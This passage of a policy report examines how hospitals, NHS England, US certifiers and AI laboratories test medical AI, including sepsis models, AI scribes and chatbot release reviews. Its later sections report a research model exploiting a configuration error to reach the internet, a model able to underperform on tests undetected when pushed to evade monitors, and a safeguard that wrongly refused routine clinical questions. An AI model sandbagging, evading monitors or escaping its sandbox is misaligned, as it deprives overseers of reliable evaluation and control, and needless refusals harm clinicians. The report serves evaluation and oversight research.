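The gap in accuracy testing between system and independent hospitals widened from 22 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2024, mostly because system hospitals tested more. But independent hospitals also use predictive AI less. Multiplying the columns shows that roughly one in five hospitals in each group uses predictive AI without reporting accuracy tests for most of its models.

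The figures for hospitals in health systems may also overstate local testing. The survey question covered tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a hospital could count a test done at another site. Epic's first sepsis model performed quite differently across nine hospitals in one network, so a result from one hospital may not hold at another in the same system.

In an analysis of the 2023 survey, hospitals with higher profit margins reported local testing more often, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. So did hospitals that had built their own tools instead of using one from their records vendor. But in 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI had at least one model from their records vendor.

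Generative AI has spread through many of the same suppliers. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5% of hospitals already used it within their records system in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to within a year. Among Epic's customers, 49% already used it, compared with 16% of Oracle's. Of the hospitals in the top fifth for operating margins, 26% were late adopters, compared with 48% of the others.

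Among hospitals that used generative AI or planned to within a year, those that tested most or all of their predictive models for accuracy and bias, and also monitored them, were 12 percentage points less likely to be using generative AI already than those that did only one of these three things. Everson and colleagues suggest that the careful hospitals were waiting for better evidence. Hospitals that did no testing were also slower to adopt than those that did one of the three, probably because they lacked skills or money.

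The questions about testing covered only predictive AI, so the survey can't show how many hospitals had checked their AI scribes. It also didn't measure whether patients did better at hospitals that tested. All the answers are self-reported, and a hospital that briefly reviewed 30 old records could give the same answer as one that ran a tool silently for six months.

### England's rules for AI scribes

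Ontario ran a central accuracy test but gave the result little weight, while England leaves the testing to suppliers and local health organisations. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* opened in January 2026 with 19 suppliers of AI scribes and had 30 by October. Suppliers certify themselves and submit evidence, including of real-world benefit in the NHS. NHS England checks only that the submission is complete. It does not endorse any product, and each NHS organisation has to make its own assessment.

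A busy clinic could easily miss that. In its press release for the launch, *NHS backs AI notetaking* (2026), NHS England described the tools as "being backed by the NHS" and said they generate transcripts accurately.

The duties on local organisations are much more demanding. Before it uses a scribe, an organisation must:

- appoint a clinical safety officer
- list the ways the product could harm patients
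- write a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the risks are acceptable
- plan how it will monitor the product
- confirm that the supplier has met its own clinical safety standard

Pilots are not exempt, and the second version of the guidance limited them to four months. NHS England also tells organisations to confirm that a scribe works for people with different accents, and warns that speech disorders can affect its accuracy. *Careless Whisper* gives a good reason to check a scribe's accuracy both across accents and for people with speech disorders.

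In July 2026 the MHRA relaxed one part of this system. NHS England's earlier guidance had treated a scribe that summarises with generative AI as a likely medical device. Under the new rules, some products that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not devices. A product offered for suggesting diagnoses is still a device, even if its label calls it administrative, according to Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS*. The law firm adds that a disclaimer won't change a product's status if the company makes medical claims for it elsewhere. NHS safety standards apply either way, but a scribe that isn't a device is exempt from device law's requirements for monitoring after sale, which leaves more of that monitoring to the buyer.

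There is little evidence of how well organisations follow the rules. NHS England doesn't seem to have published how many have completed a safety case or stopped using a scribe because of one. The registry came after organisations had already adopted scribes. Digital Health's *NHSE to launch national ambient voice technologies registry* reported that Alec Price-Forbes, England's national chief clinical information officer, called it a "tactical response" to existing use. Organisations already have to monitor their scribes, but guidance on evaluation and monitoring is still only due some time in 2026 or 2027, according to NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*.

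### American guidance and certification

In their 2025 guidance, the Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool for its intended use, how they looked for bias, and whether they will validate it on a sample that represents the place where staff will use it. They then advise hospitals to monitor tools according to risk, with frequent checks for those that inform clinical decisions and periodic checks for those that help with documentation. This puts AI scribes in the group checked less often, although a wrong drug recorded in a note could lead to a wrong prescription at the next visit.

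The Joint Commission and CHAI also want hospitals to report AI errors confidentially to an independent body, which could spot patterns that no single hospital would see. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Staff can report only the errors they notice, so reporting would probably miss most of the omissions that Ontario's evaluators found.

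In June 2026 the Joint Commission began certifying hospitals and health systems for responsible use of AI. The scheme is voluntary and, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, does not validate individual products. In August, Hughes (2026) reported in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification* that the New Jersey health system was the first to earn the certificate. Jeffries (2026) reports in *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* that a similar programme for radiology will start with ten pilot sites in 2027.

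A certificate of this kind shows that a hospital has a process for finding faults, but the schemes are too new to have produced evidence on whether the process finds them. One useful test would be to give certified and uncertified hospitals a tool with a known fault, running silently, and count how many in each group notice it.

### Small hospitals and shared testing

Small hospitals may say they lack the staff and money to test. In *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026), the Joint Commission's leaders say they designed the certificate to suit small rural clinics as well as major health systems. Their guidance suggests relying on existing safety committees and help from vendors. In England, small organisations can ask their integrated care board, the NHS body for their area, for help with safety documents.

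This help makes the paperwork easier, but a small hospital may also have too few patients to test a model. A hospital needs roughly 92 cases of sepsis to estimate a sepsis model's sensitivity to within about ten percentage points. In Tuttle's study, 3.3% of hospital stays involved sepsis, so 92 cases would take about 2,800 stays. A hospital with 25 beds, 40% of them full, and an average stay of four days has about 900 stays a year. It would need about three years to collect enough cases, and the vendor might well have replaced the model by then.

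The objection is therefore strong for tools that predict uncommon events, but much weaker for scribes, because every visit produces a note to check. At 12 minutes each, a clinician could compare 50 notes with the visit recordings in ten hours. That would expose a scribe that often records the wrong drug, though it won't detect rare errors.

Ten hospitals of that size could pool their results and reach 92 sepsis cases in under four months. They would have to agree on what counts as sepsis, and the pooled figure could hide a hospital where the model does badly. Wong and colleagues found large differences in how Epic's revised model performed across four health systems, so they recommend local validation. A small hospital could still use the pooled result to choose a product and a starting cut-off, then count its own false alarms, which build up much faster than sepsis cases.

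Electronic health record vendors could also do more of the testing. Everson and colleagues argue that vendor testing matters more when hospitals adopt AI faster than they learn to check it. These vendors have the data and the staff, but they would be testing their own products, and Epic's first sepsis model was less accurate in a Michigan test than the company had reported.

A central public test avoids that conflict and suits faults that occur wherever the product is used, such as a scribe's tendency to invent findings. One team can run a single test on behalf of every clinic in a province, as Ontario's did. But when hundreds of clinics rely on one test, a weak pass mark affects all of them. The clinics would at least need to see each product's results, so that they could reject a scribe the central buyer had approved.

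## What the cases imply for AI laboratories' release decisions

A hospital that doubts a vendor's figures can test a product before buying it. When a frontier laboratory, a company that develops the most capable general AI models, releases a chatbot to the public, no such buyer tests it on the public's behalf. People having an asthma attack may therefore be the first to find out whether the chatbot responds well to one.

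For much medical use, the laboratory's own review is the last check, because even inside hospitals, staff can open a consumer chatbot without asking anyone. *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* (Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys that found widespread unapproved use. It also cites American Medical Association figures showing that the share of physicians using AI rose from 38% in 2023 to 72% in 2026, though that includes approved tools and office work.

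### What the release reviews cover

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outside users. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI said it had delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because they did not yet meet its safety standards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

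OpenAI does have a process that can delay a release, but its stated aim at the last stage is to protect against "misuse and misalignment at scale". Misuse means using the model to do harm, and misalignment means that the model acts against its developers' intentions. ChatGPT Health's advice to the asthma patient fits neither description well, because the patient wanted help and the model gave a sensible-sounding answer that was probably wrong.

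OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers catastrophic risks under California law and systemic risks under the EU's AI Act. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the threshold is more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Medical errors mostly harm one person at a time. If, hypothetically, a chatbot's bad advice caused one extra death a day, 365 people would die in a year without any incident coming near the threshold.

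OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September, lists the seven most important things to know about the launch. They cover subjects such as hacking ability, resistance to manipulation and how easily the company can monitor the model, but not medical accuracy. OpenAI did report HealthBench scores in the longer system card, but it had set up the test wrongly and did not correct the scores until 22 September, 19 days after the release. There is no sign that the decision to release the model depended on these scores, though the error would be alarming if it had.

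Anthropic's reviews look similar. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes HealthBench results, which a comment in the Hacker News thread on the card lists as 62.7% on the original benchmark and 66.0% on the professional one. For the next version, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", but it doesn't seem to have published a comparable rating for ordinary medical error.

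Both laboratories therefore measure medical performance, OpenAI in some depth. Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements* describes how physicians review answers, identify types of failure and write criteria, including for when the model should send someone to a doctor. But neither company seems to have published a level of medical performance that a model must reach before release, though they may have private ones. Ontario also measured accuracy, but still approved the scribes that had recorded the wrong drug.

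The outside assessors, who began work in autumn 2026, have other assignments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the consultancy Accenture and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. The table draws on these announcements, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

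| Laboratory | Assessor | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training |
| OpenAI | METR | Misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) |
| OpenAI | Transluce | How well the company's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating for reward |
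| Anthropic | METR | Risk assessments, including how much AI is speeding up the company's research |

OpenAI says its first assessments focus on training and internal use, so they mostly concern the period before public release. Starting with catastrophic risks is reasonable because few people can assess them and the damage could be enormous, but it means no outside assessor is examining ordinary medical error at either company.

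### Health products from other laboratories

Like OpenAI, Anthropic is moving into medicine, and benchmarks are the usual evidence at launch. Anthropic's *Advancing Claude in healthcare and the life sciences* (2026) presented results on MedCalc, which tests medical calculations, and MedAgentBench, which tests whether a model can complete tasks in a medical record. These benchmarks suit a product for professionals better than exam questions would, but they don't show how a clinician uses the answers.

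In 2025, Google released MedGemma, a family of open models for developers of health software. It published benchmark results and told developers to validate the models for their own use, advice similar to OpenAI's about Whisper. Microsoft's best-known medical result came from a research system that solved 85.5% of 304 difficult published cases in 2025. The doctors in the comparison had to work without colleagues, books or search engines, which favored the software. Microsoft's later consumer product, Copilot Health, answers quite different questions. In January 2026, Amazon put an assistant that can read members' records into the app of One Medical, its chain of clinics. Amazon has an advantage over the others because it employs clinicians who can take over a conversation and see what happened to the patient. Like Penda, it could compare patients with and without the tool.

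### The rules in the United States and Europe

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts two kinds of software from regulation as medical devices in the United States. The first is decision-support software that advises health professionals, lets them independently review the basis for its advice, and doesn't analyse medical images or signals. The second is software that promotes a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with diagnosing or treating disease. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on both exemptions, largely in the makers' favour.

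A chatbot that tells patients how urgently to seek care doesn't fit either exemption well, because its users aren't health professionals and assessing chest pain isn't lifestyle advice. But the exemptions matter only if the software's intended use would otherwise make it a device, so OpenAI's disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment matters more, at least until the FDA decides which generative functions it will regulate.

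European device law also starts from the maker's intended purpose, but it counts advertising and sales statements as evidence of that purpose. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an assessment by an outside body before sale, and the law has no general exemption for advice that a doctor can review. The AI Act adds duties for AI in such devices. Its separate duties for the most capable general models concern systemic risk, so they don't replace that assessment when a maker has kept its chatbot outside device law.

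Neither jurisdiction's law clearly requires a laboratory to test a general chatbot's medical advice before releasing it, so the laboratory decides whether to do so.

### A release gate for medicine

A laboratory could require a model to reach a specified medical result before offering it for health questions. There is a precedent in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was delaying its most capable model because of its hacking capabilities, possibly the first time a frontier laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason.

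For medicine, the condition for release might be a maximum rate of under-triage. To show with the usual 95% confidence that its product under-triages fewer than 5% of emergencies, a laboratory would need to test it on 59 different emergencies without a miss, or 93 with one miss. The cases would have to represent the emergencies that users bring. Mount Sinai's study had six emergencies, and repeated runs of the same case don't count as new ones. Physicians would need some weeks to write 93 good cases and agree on the answers, which is a small job for a company that has already collected physicians' feedback 600,000 times.

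If the model fails, the company can delay a separate health product, but people will go on typing their symptoms into its ordinary chatbot. It could train the chatbot to refuse, but refusals also stop legitimate use. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's cyber safeguards might interrupt work unrelated to cybersecurity. In medicine, someone whose chatbot refuses to discuss chest pain may go to bed instead of seeking care.

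Holding back the whole model would avoid this problem, but the company would lose income from every other field and fall behind its competitors. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outran its ability to control them, but rolled the promise back in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if others carried on. A laboratory that won't promise to pause alone over catastrophic risks is unlikely to do so over risks to patients with asthma. It is more realistic to require laboratories to pass a test before they release separate health products or advertise medical uses. If the ordinary chatbot failed a test, the laboratory could at least be required to make a specific repair, such as ensuring that the chatbot reliably tells users to call an ambulance when they need one.

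### A study registered before launch

Drug companies register trials publicly before starting them, listing the main outcome and how they will measure it. A laboratory could do the same for a health product and promise to publish the result whatever it was. This would address the problem in IBM's slides, where a manager feared what a rigorous study might find. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it retested ChatGPT Health before July. If it had registered a study, outsiders would notice if it didn't publish the result.

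The obvious objection is delay, since Penda's randomised trial took 14 months and GPT-4o was well out of date by the end. A company could also register a study it could hardly fail, such as one that measures only accuracy.

A waiting list makes the delay less of a problem. OpenAI could have invited people from its list at random, then asked those with and without access what care they had sought. Nobody would have waited longer than they did anyway. A study of 139,000 people, the size Mateen had in mind for Kenya, would need only about one in 2,200 of those who ask ChatGPT about their health each week. Following them up would be harder than recruiting them. Many would ignore a questionnaire, and those who became seriously ill might be the least likely to answer. A company would also need consent to check medical records. ChatGPT Health's users may be unusually able to give it, since the product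 is meant for connecting records.

### Outside access before launch

AI laboratories already let outsiders test unreleased models. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of abilities such as working independently for long periods, deceiving, planning laboratory experiments and hacking. The new assessors go further by working inside the companies. The arguments about their access show what a medical version of this testing would need.

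In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the researcher Sydney Von Arx said that OpenAI's assessors had "very narrow scopes", and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

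Anthropic gave METR wider access but kept the right to redact. METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its conclusions and disclose that they rested on redacted evidence. Its readers are slightly better off than those who wanted to judge Pieces' error rate, because they know what kind of evidence is missing, but they still have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

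A test of medical advice would avoid most of this and would involve few of the commercial secrets that justify redactions in METR's report. Mount Sinai's team needed only the access any user had, and its prompts revealed nothing about how OpenAI trains models. Testers with three weeks' access to the finished product and freedom to publish could probably have found the asthma error and the unreliable crisis banner before launch.

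Independence is a more serious problem, because the laboratory picks its assessors and can decline to invite them again. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company. According to a report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion before Goodfire became one of its assessors. Goodfire turned the offer down, which counts in its favour, but a hospital would be uneasy about an auditor its vendor had tried to buy. Public standards for auditors could help, and OpenAI has backed Californian bills on such standards and on independent safety assessments.

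Real conversations would be the best material for outsiders who want to go beyond written cases, but privacy would limit their use, and removing names isn't enough to protect people. Weatherhead and colleagues simulated clinicians revealing facts about 5,000 invented patients one at a time, such as age group, sex and main diagnosis, but no direct identifiers. By the end, 80% of the patients matched fewer than five records in a population of 133,262. The median number of facts revealed was seven. The records were synthetic, and an attacker would still need another database to find a name. But a laboratory that handed over a million health chats with the names removed could still expose many people. Researchers could instead work with the chats on the company's premises, as the embedded assessors do.

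### Terms for companies that build on a model

OpenAI advised against using Whisper in high-risk settings but released it under a licence that allowed such use. A laboratory that sells access to a model through its own service has more control over how customers use it. It could require medical customers to submit test results for their intended use, report serious errors and keep enough data for someone to check the output, and it could cut off those that refused.

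A laboratory with thousands of medical customers could not examine each one closely. It would probably ask them to sign a statement, which proved to be of little use in Ontario. The laboratory also earns money from every customer it approves. A demanding test could keep out small organisations with a good idea and little money, though Penda managed a better study than most large vendors.

The maker of an open model loses such control once people have copied it. It can still write conditions into the licence, but to enforce them it has to find violators and sue them. Binding terms could therefore push careless vendors towards open models, leaving the laboratory that sets the terms with the customers who needed them least. Laboratories would still have a reason to keep the terms, because a hospital could then ask a vendor why its model came without any.

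### Access for qualified users

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. In the earlier Fable 5, a classifier passed restricted requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI similarly gives vetted security teams a version that refuses fewer legitimate requests, according to The Next Web (2026).

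A laboratory could do the same for medicine, with a full version for clinicians and a more cautious one for everyone else. But vetting users prevents misuse better than it prevents error. It can keep out people who want to build a weapon, whereas patients who suffer from bad triage advice and doctors who accept a wrong treatment mean no harm. Watson's users were mostly qualified, and Penda's clinicians often followed harmful advice from the first version of their tool. Even a licensed doctor who is able to judge an answer may get an unreliable one and not have time to judge it.

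Safeguards can also restrict legitimate users. According to Noqta's *Anthropic Fixes Claude Fable 5's Biology Safeguards* (2026), healthcare professionals complained that Fable 5 was refusing routine clinical questions. In August, two months after the release, Anthropic updated the classifier and cut switches to the weaker model by about 85%, which suggests that most of them had been unnecessary. During those two months, a doctor asking about an infection may have received a worse answer because of a safeguard intended to prevent bioterrorism.

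Restricting an AI product's medical advice to professionals would exclude people who can't reach a professional, and they have the strongest claim to that advice. This restriction makes more sense for particular functions, such as drug dosing for newborns, than for medicine as a whole.

### Staged release in Utah

A prescription-refill programme in Utah shows how a release could proceed in steps. The Star's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the programme began quietly in early 2026 and has worried some American doctors. The software, from Doctronic, renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. Under the plan announced in January, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before they go to the pharmacy. After that, the software can renew drugs in that class without prior review.

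Unlike ChatGPT Health's release, the plan covers a narrow task, states the size of each stage, and doesn't treat success with blood-pressure drugs as permission to move on to antidepressants. It is close to a release gate for each use, except that a state applies it instead of a laboratory.

Still, 250 renewals is a small sample. Even if the physicians find no serious errors in a class, the serious error rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.2%, or 1,200 in every 100,000 renewals. If a dangerous mistake occurs once in 1,000 renewals, there is a 78% chance that the first 250 won't include one. The state would need to keep reviewing a sample after the first stage and be willing to move a class of drugs back to full review. Releasing a product in stages only delays wider use unless some result would stop the next stage. OpenAI also began ChatGPT Health with a small group, but it announced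 no result that would have stopped it from expanding.

### Too many uses, too many versions

No laboratory can validate every medical use of a general model, because people ask about thousands of conditions, in many languages, for themselves and for their children. If laboratories had to validate every use before release, they could not release any general model, and patients would lose much useful help.

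A laboratory can choose which uses to test, however, and it knows more than anyone else about what people ask. It could rank uses by how often they occur and how much harm a mistake could do. Emergencies, suicidal thoughts, drug doses and advice about small children would probably rank near the top, with explanations of medical jargon and diet plans well below. The laboratory could then publish a list of the uses it had tested, with the versions tested and the results. The list would make clear that all other uses were unvalidated, which is more honest than a disclaimer covering the whole product. The ranking would miss harms that nobody had thought of, so the laboratory would also need to look for them once the product was in use.

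The pace of new versions is harder to deal with, because a study that takes a year will describe an old model. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 Instant into ChatGPT in May 2026, had GPT-5.6 by July and released GPT-6 Astra in September. A newer model is usually at least as good as the one it replaces, but not on every measure. Vellum, a software company, lists HealthBench Professional scores of 60.9% for Claude Fable 5 and 56.6% for its successor, Fable 5.1.

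Small differences like these are hard to interpret. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share an underlying model, yet Mythos 5 scored 66.0% on the same benchmark, a gap of five points. The gap probably comes from Fable's safeguards or from the scoring, since Vellum adjusts its figures for answer length. A four-point drop between versions could have a similar cause. Such a drop is a good reason to examine the answers before release, but it is weak evidence that patients are worse off.

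One workable approach would combine a slow study with a fast test. The study would follow real users of one version and show whether the product as a whole helps them. Each later version would then have to do at least as well on a fixed set of cases, some kept secret so that developers couldn't train on them. Drug regulators accept a similar shortcut when a company changes how it makes an approved medicine. The weakness is that a new version could pass the test without helping users as much, since Bean's team found that scores on questions did not predict how well people did with the models. A laboratory could reduce that risk by repeating a small user study at each major version. Some findings about older models would also still apply to newer ones. For example, a newer model wouldn't have helped Penda's clinicians if its advice had still arrived after the patient left for the pharmacy.

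### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Medicine tolerates some ignorance about a product at release because doctors can usually find a fault later and limit the damage. Epic replaced its sepsis model, and Penda rewrote its code within weeks. Those repairs came too late for any patients already harmed, but they protected later patients, and the number of people at risk at any moment was limited.

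Withdrawing a model would not undo some of the harms that laboratories worry about, such as the release of a dangerous virus that the model helped someone to make. A company also can't recall an open model that people have already downloaded, as the Whisper case shows on a much smaller scale. Statistics of the kind used for Pieces' summaries would help little. A sample can show that serious errors are rarer than one in 1,000, but that is nowhere near enough for an event that must not happen even once, and nobody could run a trial that exposed half of the world to such an event.

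Release may also be the wrong time to check a model. In September 2026, a research model at OpenAI that was still in training or testing exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught an incident in July, when OpenAI's systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier. For medical advice, however, the finished product is the right thing to test, because patients never use the earlier versions.

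Another difference is that Epic's model gave the same score whether or not a researcher was watching. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade its monitors, could deliberately underperform in a test without being caught. OpenAI had no evidence that the model did this unprompted in normal use, and Astra behaved better than its predecessor in the company's other tests. Still, a good result is weaker evidence for a model that can hide an ability than for a sepsis alarm.

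Laboratories have begun to borrow methods from other industries to manage these risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documents should be a condition of continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, an aspiration. NHS England already requires them for AI scribes, which are far easier to reason about than a new frontier model.

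The differences don't excuse laboratories from testing ordinary medical advice, which they can do on a finished product in days or weeks with existing methods. For example, a laboratory can test whether its current model tells people with asthma to go to hospital, even if it can't yet prove that its next model won't cause a catastrophe.
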